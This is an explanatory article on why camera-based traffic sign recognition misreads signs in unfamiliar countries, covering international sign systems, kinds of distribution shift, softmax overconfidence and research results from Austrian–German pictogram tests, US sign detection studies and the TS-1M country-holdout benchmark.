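# How camera-based driver assistance fails on unfamiliar countries' roads: foreign signs, wrong readings and the data that would fix them

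## What does a driver-assistance camera read, and how do road signs differ between countries?

Driver assistance refers to car functions that warn the driver, or control speed and steering, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Many of these functions depend on a camera behind the windscreen. Software searches the camera's images for lane markings, vehicles, people and road signs. Traffic sign recognition is the part of this software that finds signs and identifies what they show. It reached the market in 2008 with Opel's Insignia and at first covered little more than the round speed-limit signs common across Europe.

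Current systems use neural networks, which learn to recognise signs from large collections of labelled photographs taken in particular countries. The car may be driven in another country, where signs have different colours, words or meanings, or where some have no counterpart in the training photographs. Researchers call such a gap between training data and real use a distribution shift. How much harm it does depends partly on which step of the software the foreign sign disrupts.

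### From the camera image to the dashboard

When a camera image contains a round sign with a red rim and the number 50, the software starts with detection, which means locating the sign without yet deciding which kind it is. *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and German research institutions, treats detection as a choice between sign and background. Detection produces a rectangle around the sign. In the next step, classification, the software cuts out the rectangle and assigns it to one of the model's classes, in this case "speed limit 50".

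Detection and classification can run on separate networks. In a sample program from the chip maker NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to car manufacturers, a network named DriveNet finds the signs and a second one, SignNet, classifies the cropped images. If detection misses a sign, the driver still sees the previous limit on the dashboard, while a classification error makes the dashboard show a different limit from the one on the sign.

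Wu and colleagues explain that classification is the harder job because there are many classes, they often differ by a single digit, some are rare, and the signs are small. Through a lens with a 60-degree view, the scene 50 metres ahead is about 58 metres wide. In an image 960 pixels wide, the width to which NVIDIA reduces its demonstration videos, a sign 60 centimetres across takes up roughly ten pixels of that width. The system has to distinguish a 50 from a 60 at that resolution or wait until the car is closer.

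A single image is therefore not enough. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a sign that becomes legible at 50 metres stays in view for just under two seconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second records it about 50 times. The classifier may read the speed limit as 50 in most of these images, and as 60 or 80 in the few where motion blurs the sign or a lorry hides half of it. A finished product therefore needs to follow the sign from image to image, which is called tracking, and accept a reading only when enough images agree. NVIDIA leaves tracking out of its sample program and warns developers that they may notice flickering. Requiring many images to agree removes random errors, but it doesn't help when the classifier misreads an unfamiliar design the same way every time.

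The software then compares the camera's reading with a digital map. Satellite navigation places the car on a road in the map, which holds a speed limit for that road. When camera and map both give 50, the software keeps the reading. When they differ, it needs a rule for choosing between them, and neither is always right. The map may predate roadworks, and the camera has nothing to read where the general law sets the limit and no sign displays it.

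Driver-assistance functions use the speed limit that the camera reads in different ways. Some only display a small picture of the sign on the dashboard. Others warn the driver with a flashing symbol or a sound when the car exceeds the limit. Others help control the car, for instance by changing the speed that the cruise control holds. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can combine all three, telling the driver the limit and warning them or slowing the car when they exceed it. A wrong reading of 80 is more serious when the cruise control accelerates to match it than when it only appears on a display, where the driver can ignore it.

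### Two sign systems and the room they leave

Most of the world's road signs descend from one of two systems, and a good number of countries mix them.

A United Nations conference concluded the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals on 8 November 1968, and the treaty came into force in June 1978. The United Nations' status record, *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, lists 75 states as parties. The United Kingdom and Spain signed the treaty but never ratified it, although British signs follow its pattern. The record does not list the United States, China, Japan or Australia. The convention gives each class of sign a characteristic shape and colour, and it favours drawings over words so that foreigners can understand the signs. For example, a triangle with a red border warns, and a circle with a red border usually prohibits or restricts.

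The United States follows the Federal Highway Administration's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), and its signs use more text. An American speed limit sign is a white rectangle with the words "speed limit" above the number, so a model trained only on red circles has had no similar examples. Warning signs are yellow diamonds. AARoads Wiki's *Warning sign* also lists the diamond in Canada, Mexico, Australia, Japan and Ireland, though the rest of Europe does not use it. China's warning signs are triangles, as in Europe, but with a black border on a yellow background.

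Countries within the Vienna system do not all have the same signs, because the treaty itself allows differences. Under Article 3 of the consolidated text that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published with the amendments up to 2006, no party has to adopt every sign. Where the convention has no sign for a rule, a party may design its own, provided that the design fits the general system. Where the convention offers alternatives, Article 5 requires each country to choose one for its whole territory, but only to "endeavour" to agree on the choice with its neighbours. Article 9 offers two models of warning sign. Article 8 lets countries change the prescribed symbols as long as they keep the essential characteristics, and it requires any wording to be in the national language. A country that joins also has 15 years to replace signs that do not conform, so old and new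 designs can stand on the same roads for a long time.

A revision of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals will soon remove some of the choices it leaves to countries. Lithuania and Luxembourg proposed the revision, which the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025) put before the parties. It takes effect on 12 November 2026 for every party except Chile and the Netherlands, according to the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026). *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a post on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, describes two of the changes. The octagon becomes the only stop sign, replacing an older design, a triangle inside a circle, that the post attributes to Cuba and Pakistan. Signs that order drivers to do something must be blue, whereas much of Latin America has used a red rim.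 The revision will make sign recognition easier, but only gradually, because governments still have to change their own rules and then the signs on the roads. It also seems likely to leave some options in place, since a working text for the revision, UNECE (2021), kept the choice between a white and a yellow background for triangular warning signs.

### Five kinds of difference

The most obvious difference is background colour. Wu and colleagues point out that warning signs are yellow in Poland but white in neighbouring Germany. Sweden also uses yellow, because a white sign is hard to see against snow. The change is trivial to a human driver, but a network trained only on German photographs has had no examples to teach it that the background colour is unimportant.

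The pictogram, the drawing inside the sign, varies too. Sweden's general warning sign has a vertical line where signs elsewhere have an exclamation mark. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares the same four signs from several regions and singles out the Chinese and American no-overtaking signs as having patterns of their own. Smaller variations are common. Austrian and Swedish signs show people as realistic silhouettes, while other countries use stylised figures. Sweden also puts a red bar across the symbol on prohibition signs that have no bar in most of Europe.

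Third, signs differ in their text and language. Even the stop sign, perhaps the most uniform sign in the world, carries local languages in the examples that Zhao and colleagues collected from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia. Its octagonal shape and red background help a camera identify it, but the small panels below signs have no such cues. Article 8 of the convention allows a country to use these panels, in its own language, to restrict a sign to certain hours or vehicles. If a camera reads a speed limit of 50 correctly but can't read the panel restricting it to night-time, it will apply the limit during the day too.

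Many speed limit signs don't show units. A 50 in a red ring means 50 miles per hour (about 80 km/h) in Britain but 50 km/h (about 31 mph) in France. A better classifier can't resolve this difference, because "50" is the correct reading in both countries. The software has to determine the unit from the car's position and its map. Between Northern Ireland and Ireland, for example, limits change from miles to kilometres per hour on ordinary roads with no border stop, and the software has to switch units there.

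The last kind concerns where a sign begins to apply, where it ends and who must obey it. Under Article 13 of the UNECE text, a prohibition applies from the sign until a contrary sign or, if there is none, until the next intersection. Whether the authorities must repeat the sign after the intersection depends on national law. A zone sign applies to all roads in the zone until a sign marks the exit. So if an ordinary sign and a zone sign both show 30, only the zone sign still applies after the first side street. The software must therefore distinguish the two signs and detect the intersection, and it may need a map to do the latter.

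Town signs can change the speed limit without showing a number. Under the convention, a country's rules for built-up areas generally apply from the sign at the entrance to a town until the sign at the exit. For years, car systems could not recognise these signs because they look so much like direction signs. Some countries have also opted out of the provision through reservations, which are formal exceptions that a state declares when it joins. Under Finland's reservation, as recorded by the United Nations, a sign with a place name gives only the name, and separate symbols mark the built-up area. Switzerland does not consider itself bound by the provision. It also reserves the right to let drivers pass vehicles with a maximum speed of 30 km/h despite a no-overtaking sign, so reading that sign correctly is not enough to determine the rule.

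These five kinds of difference need different fixes. Colour, pictogram and wording are visible in the image, so a system can learn them from more photographs. Wu and colleagues, who use software to describe signs and compare them across countries, record eight properties for each sign: category, shape, three colours, symbol, text and language. None of these properties includes how far along the road a limit applies, or the limit's unit when it isn't printed on the sign. To supply that information, a manufacturer needs to know the country's law and have a reliable way to tell which country the car is in.

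Some signs have no equivalent abroad. Australia has warning signs for kangaroos and koalas, and Svalbard has them for polar bears. Article 3 of the Vienna Convention allows member countries to use such national signs, but a model cannot classify them correctly if it has no class for them.

### Separate recognisers for separate markets

Developers have long known that signs differ between countries. Mapillary, a platform to which volunteers upload street photographs, was already building separate sign recognisers in 2015, though for mapping rather than for cars. In *Traffic Sign Updates*, on the company's blog, Yubin presented new packages for Australia, Brazil and Canada and updated ones for Europe and the United States, giving the variation in signs between countries as the reason. The American update covered speed limits for the first time, and the Australian package included koala and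 kangaroo signs. Europe remained a single package, to which Mapillary added 32 signs with national variants.

NVIDIA's SignNet, a product meant for vehicles, divides the world in a similar way, with versions for the United States, the European Union and Japan.

| Market | Classes in Mapillary's 2015 packages, from Yubin | Distinct labels in SignNet, from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84 | 273 |
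| Europe / European Union | 79 | 232 |
| Canada | 86 | none offered |
| Brazil | 82 | none offered |
| Australia | 75 | none offered |
| Japan | none offered | 151 |

The counts give an idea of how much of each list is local, but they don't measure quality, since one developer may give every speed limit its own class and another may group them together. Zhao and colleagues looked for categories shared by ten public collections of sign images and settled on 46 widely used ones. The American collection contained 27 of these and the Iranian one 26, partly because the collections were incomplete.

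The sample program uses the American model by default, and a developer must select the European or Japanese one by hand. A car that crosses borders needs to switch models automatically, and it needs a suitable model for each country. For countries outside the three markets, NVIDIA says only that the European model "may be appropriate" where a country follows the Vienna Convention. The caution is justified, because warning signs differ even between Poland and Germany, which are both in the market the European model was built for.

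## Why does a recogniser trained in one country misread another country's signs?

Developers train a sign classifier by adjusting a network until its output matches the labels on the training photographs. The network learns to rely on whatever edges, colours and shapes were enough to tell the training classes apart, and is never given a rule such as "a triangle with a red border is a warning". A foreign sign may lack those features even if a driver would understand it at first sight.

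### Four shifts

The model is trained on images from a source country, and the car drives in a target country. Researchers describe the change between the two using x for the image of a sign and y for its correct class. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y) is how often each class occurs. P(x given y) describes what the signs of one class look like. P(y given x), which the classifier estimates, is the probability that a particular image belongs to a class.

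The table uses the definitions in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), which adds new classes as a separate case because the usual definitions of shift leave them out.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs look different (covariate shift) | P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays the same | Poland's yellow warning triangle means the same as Germany's white one |
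| Class frequencies change (prior probability shift) | P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays the same | A 60 sign looks the same in two countries but is rare in one of them |
| The same appearance means something else (concept shift) | P(y given x) changes, P(x) stays the same | A 50 in a red ring means 50 km/h in France and about 80 km/h in Britain |
| New classes appear | The target country has values of y that are absent from the training data | Australia's kangaroo sign |

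The classifier learned P(y given x) only from its training images, so its output for a yellow triangle is an extrapolation. A change in appearance alone can therefore cause errors, although in theory it should do no harm because the correct answer for each image stays the same. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that where the source and target images don't overlap, a change in P(y given x) is not well defined, because the source has no value to compare with. Images alone therefore can't show whether an unfamiliar sign expresses an old rule in a new colour or a different rule, so someone who knows the country's law has to decide.

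Class frequencies matter most when the image is unclear, since a sharp image of a 60 is clearly a 60 in both the source and the target country. Suppose that motion blur leaves an image that fits a 50 and a 60 equally well. If the source country has nine 50 signs for every 60, the best answer is 50, with a 90% probability of being right. In a target country where the two signs are equally common, the same answer is right only half the time. The probability of each sign given the image, P(y given x), has therefore changed even though neither sign looks any different. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also lists this side effect for this kind of shift.

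The British 50 counts as a concept shift if y stands for the speed limit in km/h, because the correct answer then changes for every speed limit sign in the country. Nothing changes at the border if y is just the number on the sign. In *The Junior Programmers are at it again*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, the owner of a Canadian Model S described a trip into the United States during which the car, with its display switched to miles, showed a 50 mph sign as 30. A unit error may be the cause, and the number fits well because 50 km/h is about 31 mph, but one owner's account of old firmware is weak evidence. Concept shift generally requires further training on newly labelled examples, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Unit errors are easier to fix, because the car's position is enough to correct them.

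Sign classes missing from the training data are harder to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer claims the system is safe. The paper distinguishes this case from a rare European sign with too few training images, and from a European sign that the model failed to learn because of how the developer set up the training. The driver may see the same wrong reading in all three cases, but the first requires a new class for the Chinese sign, the second requires more images of the rare sign, and the third requires different training settings.

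A car that crosses a border usually meets several shifts at once. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) analyses two of them mathematically, changed class frequencies and a new class. To make the problem solvable, it assumes that the known classes look the same in both datasets, but road signs of the same class often look different from one country to another.

### Why an unknown sign gets a confident label

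The usual sign recogniser is a closed-set classifier, a model that must choose among its trained classes even for a sign it has never seen. The reason lies in its last step, a formula called softmax. The network first gives each class a score, which can be any positive or negative number. Softmax then raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

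probability of class j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 100%. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this a closed-world assumption, because it leaves no probability for anything outside those classes.

A small classifier whose only classes are "no overtaking", "speed limit 50" and "speed limit 60" has no way to answer "none of these". If the camera finds a round sign that sets a minimum distance between vehicles, the network might give "no overtaking" a score of 4, "speed limit 50" a score of 1 and "speed limit 60" a score of 0, because the sign shows two cars, as the no-overtaking sign does. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software takes their exponentials (54.6, 2.7 and 1) and divides each by the total, 58.3. This gives 94%, 5% and 2%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The software then reports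 a no-overtaking sign with 94% confidence.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. It depends only on the differences between them, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0. Low scores for every class could indicate that the sign resembles nothing in the training data, but the percentages don't show this. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar signs therefore use the raw scores.

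A manufacturer can set the software to ignore readings below, say, 90% confidence. This works when the unfamiliar sign resembles all the known classes about equally. Scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 become confidences of 39%, 32% and 29%, so the software would show nothing. The rule fails in the example above, where the foreign sign shares a feature with one known class. This is likely on real roads, because countries use the same few shapes and colours for different rules.

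*GIM* (2020) demonstrates the problem with a network trained on three groups of points. When the researchers added a fourth group, the network assigned it to the third class with high confidence. The final layer separates classes with straight lines, and everything on one side of a line belongs to a known class, however far it lies from any training example. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites a proof that ReLU networks, a very common type, can make predictions with arbitrarily high confidence when an input's values are enlarged far enough. It also notes that softmax confidence is the only measure of uncertainty in most of today's networks. Older methods have a similar weakness. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) points out that the support vector machine, for example, divides all possible inputs into two halves, which leaves no region for the unknown.

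This kind of error can also occur without foreign signs. In *Traffic Sign ID/Detection*, a thread on Mapillary's forum, a user listed markers for Maryland state highways 27, 30, 31 and 88 that the company's software had labelled as speed limits. The user's report is undated and doesn't show whether the software had a class for route markers. If it had none, "speed limit" would be the natural label, since both signs combine a large number with a word or two of text.

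### Why more frames don't help

Combining a classifier's readings of several frames, or images, of the same sign reduces random errors. Suppose the classifier misreads 20% of frames, its errors are independent, and the software takes a majority vote over five frames. The vote fails only if at least three frames are misread, which happens about 6% of the time (5.1% for exactly three, 0.6% for four and 0.03% for five). With nine frames, the figure falls to about 2%. The true rate would be lower if the misreadings differed from each other, because the calculation assumes they all give the same wrong label.

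If a sign has an unfamiliar design and the classifier misreads it in 95% of frames, a majority vote over five frames is wrong 99.9% of the time, even if the correct readings occur at random. Voting favours the label that is most common in single frames, so here it discards the occasional correct reading.

Even on domestic roads, a classifier's errors on successive images of the same sign partly depend on each other. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used series of images of German signs, each showing one sign as a car approached. They added rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and six other disturbances, and cut each series to ten frames. The classifier was wrong in 7.89% of single frames. Majority voting across frames reduced this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.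 If the errors had been independent at the same single-frame rate, the ten-frame vote would have been wrong in fewer than one series in a thousand. The researchers attribute the dependence to systematic mistakes caused by conditions that stay constant or change slowly as the car approaches, such as dirt on the lens.

Groß and colleagues used only German signs, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of a foreign design. A sign's design changes even less from frame to frame than the weather does, and nothing in the frames would reveal the mistake, so the software needs another source of information to detect it. They suggest using the car's satellite position, which can show that the car is outside the country the model was built for, but they didn't include this check in their experiment.

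### An experiment with Austrian and German signs

The effect of a change of pictogram alone is hard to measure with real photographs, because collections from different countries also differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues found that the public collections they combined had inconsistent standards, different numbers of categories and different criteria for classifying signs.

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, avoided the problem by making their own images. A designer had proposed new Austrian pictograms that people could read more easily, and the team wanted to know whether machines could read them too. They compared the current Austrian signs, the proposed ones and the German signs across 24 classes (18 prohibitions and six warnings).

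The team started with 14 signs cut from photographs of Austrian highways, half of them round and half triangular. Software replaced each sign's pictogram with the others of the same sign type, and mirrored copies doubled the number of backgrounds. This gave 336 clean images per design. The team then made 250 degraded versions of each image, adding effects such as noise, blur or rain and lowering the resolution to imitate distance. Repeating this three times for each of the three designs produced 756,000 images. Within each repetition, corresponding images differed only in the pictogram and had the same background and even the same pattern of rain.

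The team trained 108 models on these images, using two types of network, three designs, three repetitions and six training sets (one for each of five levels of degradation and one that combined them). One of the network types, by Li and Wang, had reached 99.66% accuracy on a widely used German benchmark. The table shows that network's accuracy after training on all levels of degradation.

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian signs | Tested on proposed Austrian signs | Tested on German signs |
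|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89% | 80.18% | 83.94% |
| Proposed Austrian | not tested | 98.68% | 75.33% |
| German | 82.03% | 77.35% | 98.85% |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.67% | 85.48% | 98.71% |
| All three designs | 98.48% | 98.30% | 98.51% |

Each model read about 99% of the signs correctly when it had trained on their design, and the small differences between designs were not statistically significant. Models trained on a single design read between 75% and 84% correctly on a design they had not seen in training. The other network type, a small ResNet, showed the same pattern, with about 98% on its own design and 73% to 80% on others. No design was harder to learn than the others, so the drop in accuracy came from the change of design.

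Maletzky and colleagues judged that Austria's proposed signs look more like Germany's than Austria's current signs do, yet recognisers transferred better between the German and current Austrian signs. The team had no explanation for this. Manufacturers therefore need to test a recogniser on another set of signs even when those signs look similar to the ones it was trained on.

A few classes of sign caused most of the loss in accuracy. The German-trained model recognised only 1.13% of the current Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and it often read them as signs that ban all trucks. All the models frequently read an unfamiliar design of the motorcycle ban as a truck ban. They still read most of the other classes accurately. In a test with 24 equally common classes, misreading every sign in one class lowers average accuracy by about four percentage points, so the German-trained model's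 fall of 17 points on the current Austrian signs is equivalent to misreading four whole classes. A driver would find that the system reads most signs well but gets a few types wrong nearly every time, which an average accuracy of 82% doesn't show.

Sharper images did little to improve recognition of unfamiliar designs. Models trained and tested with the mildest image degradation got over 99% of familiar designs right but only 68% to 82% of unfamiliar ones. With the strongest degradation, models trained and tested at that level got about 95% of familiar designs and 70% to 75% of unfamiliar ones right. These results suggest that a recogniser that misreads a foreign sign will often make the same mistake as the car gets closer and the picture becomes clearer.

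Maletzky and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which parts of a sign the models used. This method works backwards from the network's output through its layers to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the decision. The models relied on the pictogram and not on the background, but sometimes on only part of the pictogram. For example, Austria's warning about wrong-way drivers shows three cars and an arrow. The models made almost no use of the arrow and the car at the top, because the two cars at the bottom were enough to tell this sign from the other 23.

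The same maps may explain some of the failures. Austria's current pedestrian-crossing sign has thin zebra stripes that are hard to see, and models trained on it relied on the figure of the person. Models trained on the German and proposed designs, which have bolder stripes, relied heavily on the stripes. The model trained on current Austrian signs recognised only 70% of the proposed pedestrian-crossing signs and 29% of the proposed cyclist-crossing signs. The motorcycle ban sign shows a rider in the current Austrian and German designs but not in the proposed one, where the models relied more on the front wheel.

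A relevance map shows which parts of an image mattered to a model, but it doesn't prove why the model failed on another image. Maletzky and colleagues say that confirming these explanations would take further experiments. Their broader hypothesis is that people try to understand what a pictogram means, whereas a network only learns to tell a fixed set of pictograms apart, and small, meaningless details can be enough for that. The results fit this hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

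The percentages don't transfer directly to cars on sale. The images were synthetic crops, deliberately made harder than normal, with no rotation or changes of perspective. The team did not test detection because they expected a new pictogram to have little effect on it. Four of the 24 classes don't exist in Germany, so the team made German versions by hand. One of these was an exact copy of the Austrian sign, which made the comparison slightly easier for the models. Every test sign belonged to a known class and all classes were equally common, so the experiment measured only the effect of changes in appearance, not that of new classes, changed frequencies or different units.

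Most of the study's models learned only one sign design, while manufacturers generally train on signs from many countries. This is the study's largest difference from real products. In an appendix, a model trained on both the current Austrian and the German signs reached 85.48% on the proposed Austrian signs, compared with 80.18% and 77.35% for models trained on only one of the two. Adding the proposed signs themselves to the training data raised the figure to 98.30%. Results in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training on signs from far more countries narrows the loss further.

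Even the model trained on two designs had severe gaps. It misread 93.3% of the proposed child-warning signs as cyclist crossings, and about half of the proposed motorcycle bans as truck bans. The relevance maps hardly changed when the team trained on several designs. Maletzky and colleagues conclude that such models use the same parts of the sign as before but learn that several patterns can stand for the same class. They can still misread a design that matches none of those patterns, including a new one from their own country. If Austria adopted the proposed pictograms, even the classifier in a car that never left the country would probably need an update.

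## How much accuracy is lost when the country changes?

No single percentage describes how much worse sign recognition gets abroad, because researchers have tested both detectors and classifiers, with training images from one country or from many. Early evidence comes from the United States, whose signs differ sharply from the European signs most researchers had studied.

### American speed limit signs

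By 2013 some researchers thought sign detection was largely solved. In a competition on German road images, one of the eighteen teams, VISICS, had found every prohibition sign without a false alarm. *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014) tested that team's method on American signs. The method adds up colour values and edge strengths over many small rectangles of the image, and a learning algorithm selects the sums that best separate signs from everything else.

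Møgelmose and colleagues first checked their own version on the German prohibition signs, then retrained it on American signs and tested it on new American images.

| Signs | Share detected | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| German prohibition signs | 93% | 0.07 |
| American stop signs | 93.6% | 0.09 |
| American warning signs | 89.2% | 0.09 |
| American speed limit signs | 47.7% | 1.64 |

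Stop signs and yellow warning diamonds have strong colours and distinctive shapes, and the detector found them about as reliably as the German signs. A speed limit sign is a white rectangle, with few features for the detector to recognise. Many of the speed limit signs it missed were clear in the image, and its false detections could be almost any object.

The team also added tracking, which accepted a sign only after the detector found it in three consecutive images. With tracking, the system caught 76 of 77 stop signs and 60 of 62 warning signs, with only three false alarms in total. They did not try it on speed limit signs because the detector missed too many of them.

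A year later, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, repeated the test with more colour images, better colour correction and a second, newer detector. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are signs. A more lenient setting finds more signs but also raises more false alarms, so the area combines the results for all settings. A perfect detector scores 100.

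Both detectors scored above 98 on the European classes. The newer one reached 98.98 on American warning diamonds, 96.11 on stop signs and 96.17 on signs that forbid a turn. On speed limit signs both stayed below 90, still far better than the 2014 detector's 23.5. Møgelmose and colleagues also ran the detectors on stop signs and speed limit signs with only colour or only shape information. Shape was the stronger cue for both, and the older detector failed completely on speed limit signs when it had only colour information.

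The 47.7% came from a detector trained on American signs, so it doesn't measure how a European system would perform in America. It shows that white rectangles were hard for this type of detector even with local training images. Neither study tested a detector trained in Europe on American roads. Møgelmose and colleagues assumed that American signs look so different that any detector would at least need retraining. The figures are also a poor guide to cars sold today, because neural networks learn features from the images instead of relying on sums that a researcher designed.

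### Separating a hard country from an unfamiliar one

A model may do worse abroad because it wasn't trained on the country's signs, or because that country's test images are harder for any model. The images may be blurrier, for example, or the list of classes may contain more signs that are easy to confuse. Comparing the model's scores at home and abroad doesn't separate these two causes.

A second model, trained on images from the target country, can separate them. Suppose that a source-country model reads 95% of signs correctly at home and 85% abroad, while a locally trained model reads 88% of the same foreign test images. The drop of ten points then splits in two:

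(95 − 88) + (88 − 85) = 7 + 3

Of the ten points lost, seven come from the harder test, because the local model also falls seven points short of 95%. The other three come from the change of country, and local training images could recover roughly that much. The part due to difficulty was clearly large for American speed limit signs, but close to zero in Maletzky and colleagues' experiment with Austrian and German pictograms.

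The comparison is only fair if the local model uses the same type of network and a similar amount of data. A local model trained on a few hundred images may do badly itself, which would make the loss from changing country look smaller than it is.

A manufacturer is more likely to add foreign images to its existing collection than to train a separate model for each country. A more useful test for that case compares a model trained on images from every country with one trained on images from every country except the target country. Leaving out the target country's images is called a target holdout.

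### Training on two countries

An early worldwide test used much narrower training data. For *TSCLIP*, Zhao and colleagues combined ten public collections into a set of about 191,000 images covering 46 selected sign classes. They trained models on the Chinese and Slovenian collections and tested them on the other eight, then repeated the test, training on the Russian and American collections. They trained on two collections at a time because none of the ten contains all 46 classes.

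TSCLIP is based on CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, all of the same length, and its training brings the lists of matching images and texts closer together. To classify a sign, the software compares the image's list with that of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and picks the class with the closest match.

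CLIP can be fine-tuned on road signs, which means training it further on a smaller set of sign images. This makes it better at the signs in those images, but it can also damage the general knowledge that helps it with signs from elsewhere. TSCLIP therefore mixes part of the original model back in after each round of training:

new weights = β × original weights + (1 − β) × fine-tuned weights

Weights are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. The original model's share, β, shrinks as training goes on and also depends on how well the fine-tuned model performs compared with the original.

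Zhao and colleagues report that TSCLIP did far better than conventional image networks on the regions left out of training. The test was easier than a real border crossing in one respect, because the models had training examples for all 46 sign classes. Mapillary's collection, one of the eight used for testing, covers the whole world, so it may well include signs from the countries used for training.

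### Leaving out one country at a time

TS-1M, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in 2026, is much larger, with 454 classes and 1,267,558 images from public datasets, government data portals and other websites. Around 293,000 of the images are rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered copies, which leaves about 975,000 originals. TS-1M groups signs that look similar and mean the same thing into one class, but keeps different speed limits and left and right versions of a sign separate.

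Ten of the datasets serve as targets. For each one, the team trained every model again in four steps:

1. They removed all images that came from the target dataset, including those meant for training.
2. They removed images from the same region in all other sources, along with any altered copies.
3. They fine-tuned the model on what was left.
4. They tested it on the target dataset's test images.

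When the target dataset was Chinese, the other Chinese datasets in TS-1M were also left out of training. Mapillary's dataset is worldwide and has no single region, so when it was the target, only its own images were left out. "Region" probably means country, since the team's list of datasets mostly gives a country under that heading. If so, a model tested on Polish signs had still trained on signs from Germany, Belgium and Slovenia.

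To get one figure for each model, Zhao and colleagues weighted its accuracy on each target by the number of test images:

average = sum of (test images × accuracy) / total test images

ResNet50, a widely used image network, averaged 89.0% accuracy, and CLIP averaged 93.5%. On the Polish target, ResNet50 reached 84.6% and CLIP 97.2%. CLIP had the highest accuracy of the 19 models on nine of the ten targets.

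These results are evidence that a model can read another country's signs without a large loss of accuracy. ResNet50 and CLIP were trained on the same road-sign images, none of them from Poland, yet ResNet50 misread 15.4% of the Polish signs and CLIP only 2.8%.

The reason for CLIP's advantage is less clear. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning from text helps, but note that the models also differ in architecture, earlier training and fine-tuning method. The holdout applies only to the fine-tuning, and CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of images and captions that may have included photographs of Polish streets. Such exposure isn't enough by itself, though, since CLIP without fine-tuning recognised fewer than 10% of the signs in TS-1M's main test.

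### How much of the gap comes from the country?

The holdout scores alone don't show how well the same models would have done if trained on local images. An earlier version of the TS-1M paper offers a rough comparison, because Zhao and colleagues trained each model once on TS-1M and tested it on the same ten datasets. All ten are also sources of TS-1M, so the models had probably trained on signs from every target country, although the paper described the datasets as independent of the training data.

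| Target dataset | Classes in the original dataset | ResNet50, earlier version | CLIP, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 43 | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| Belgium | 62 | 98.47% | 99.21% |
| Russia | 106 | 98.09% | 99.68% |
| China | 127 | 96.79% | 98.98% |
| Iran | 43 | 95.76% | 99.27% |
| Turkey | 91 | 92.83% | 99.77% |
| United States | 175 | 92.55% | 97.19% |
| Poland | 92 | 87.57% | 99.26% |
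| Slovenia | 200 | 86.10% | 95.69% |
| Worldwide (Mapillary) | 313 | 85.54% | 91.18% |
| Weighted average | | 91.50% | 95.78% |

ResNet50's scores differ by more than 14 points across the datasets, even though they all come from one training run. The two datasets with the most classes were the hardest, but the Polish one was nearly as hard with only 92 classes. A manufacturer that tested ResNet50 on German and then Polish signs would see a 12-point drop and might attribute it to the change of country, although the model had probably trained on both countries' signs.

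Leaving the target country out of training lowered accuracy from these scores by an average of about 2.5 points for ResNet50 and 2.3 for CLIP. On the Polish signs, the drop was about 3.0 points for ResNet50 and 2.1 for CLIP. Most of ResNet50's errors on Polish signs therefore have little to do with missing Polish training images, since it already misread one Polish sign in eight when its training data probably included such images.

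The estimate is rough because other details of the test may have changed between the two versions. The earlier scores could also be too high if some training and test photographs show the same physical sign, and leaving out a country would then reduce accuracy by less than estimated.

A loss of two or three percentage points can still mean many more mistakes. CLIP's error rate on Polish signs rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, nearly a fourfold increase, while ResNet50's rose from 12.4% to 15.4%, an increase of about a quarter. Local images would therefore remove a much larger share of CLIP's mistakes, even though ResNet50's accuracy would improve by more percentage points.

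The size of the sign in the image matters about as much as the country. In TS-1M's main test, where no country was left out, ResNet50 read 92.6% of all signs correctly but only 87.7% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. For CLIP, the figures were 95.3% and 93.1%. The small signs may include a different mix of classes, so size may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a car reading a distant sign faces this problem at home as well as abroad.

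### What the benchmark leaves out

TS-1M contains only images already cropped to the sign, so it measures classification and not detection. If a detector finds 90% of the signs and the classifier reads 93.5% of those correctly, the system reads 84% of all signs correctly from a single image. A loss in detection abroad would add to the loss TS-1M measures. Wu and colleagues examine detection directly, with a detector trained on German images and tested on Polish ones.

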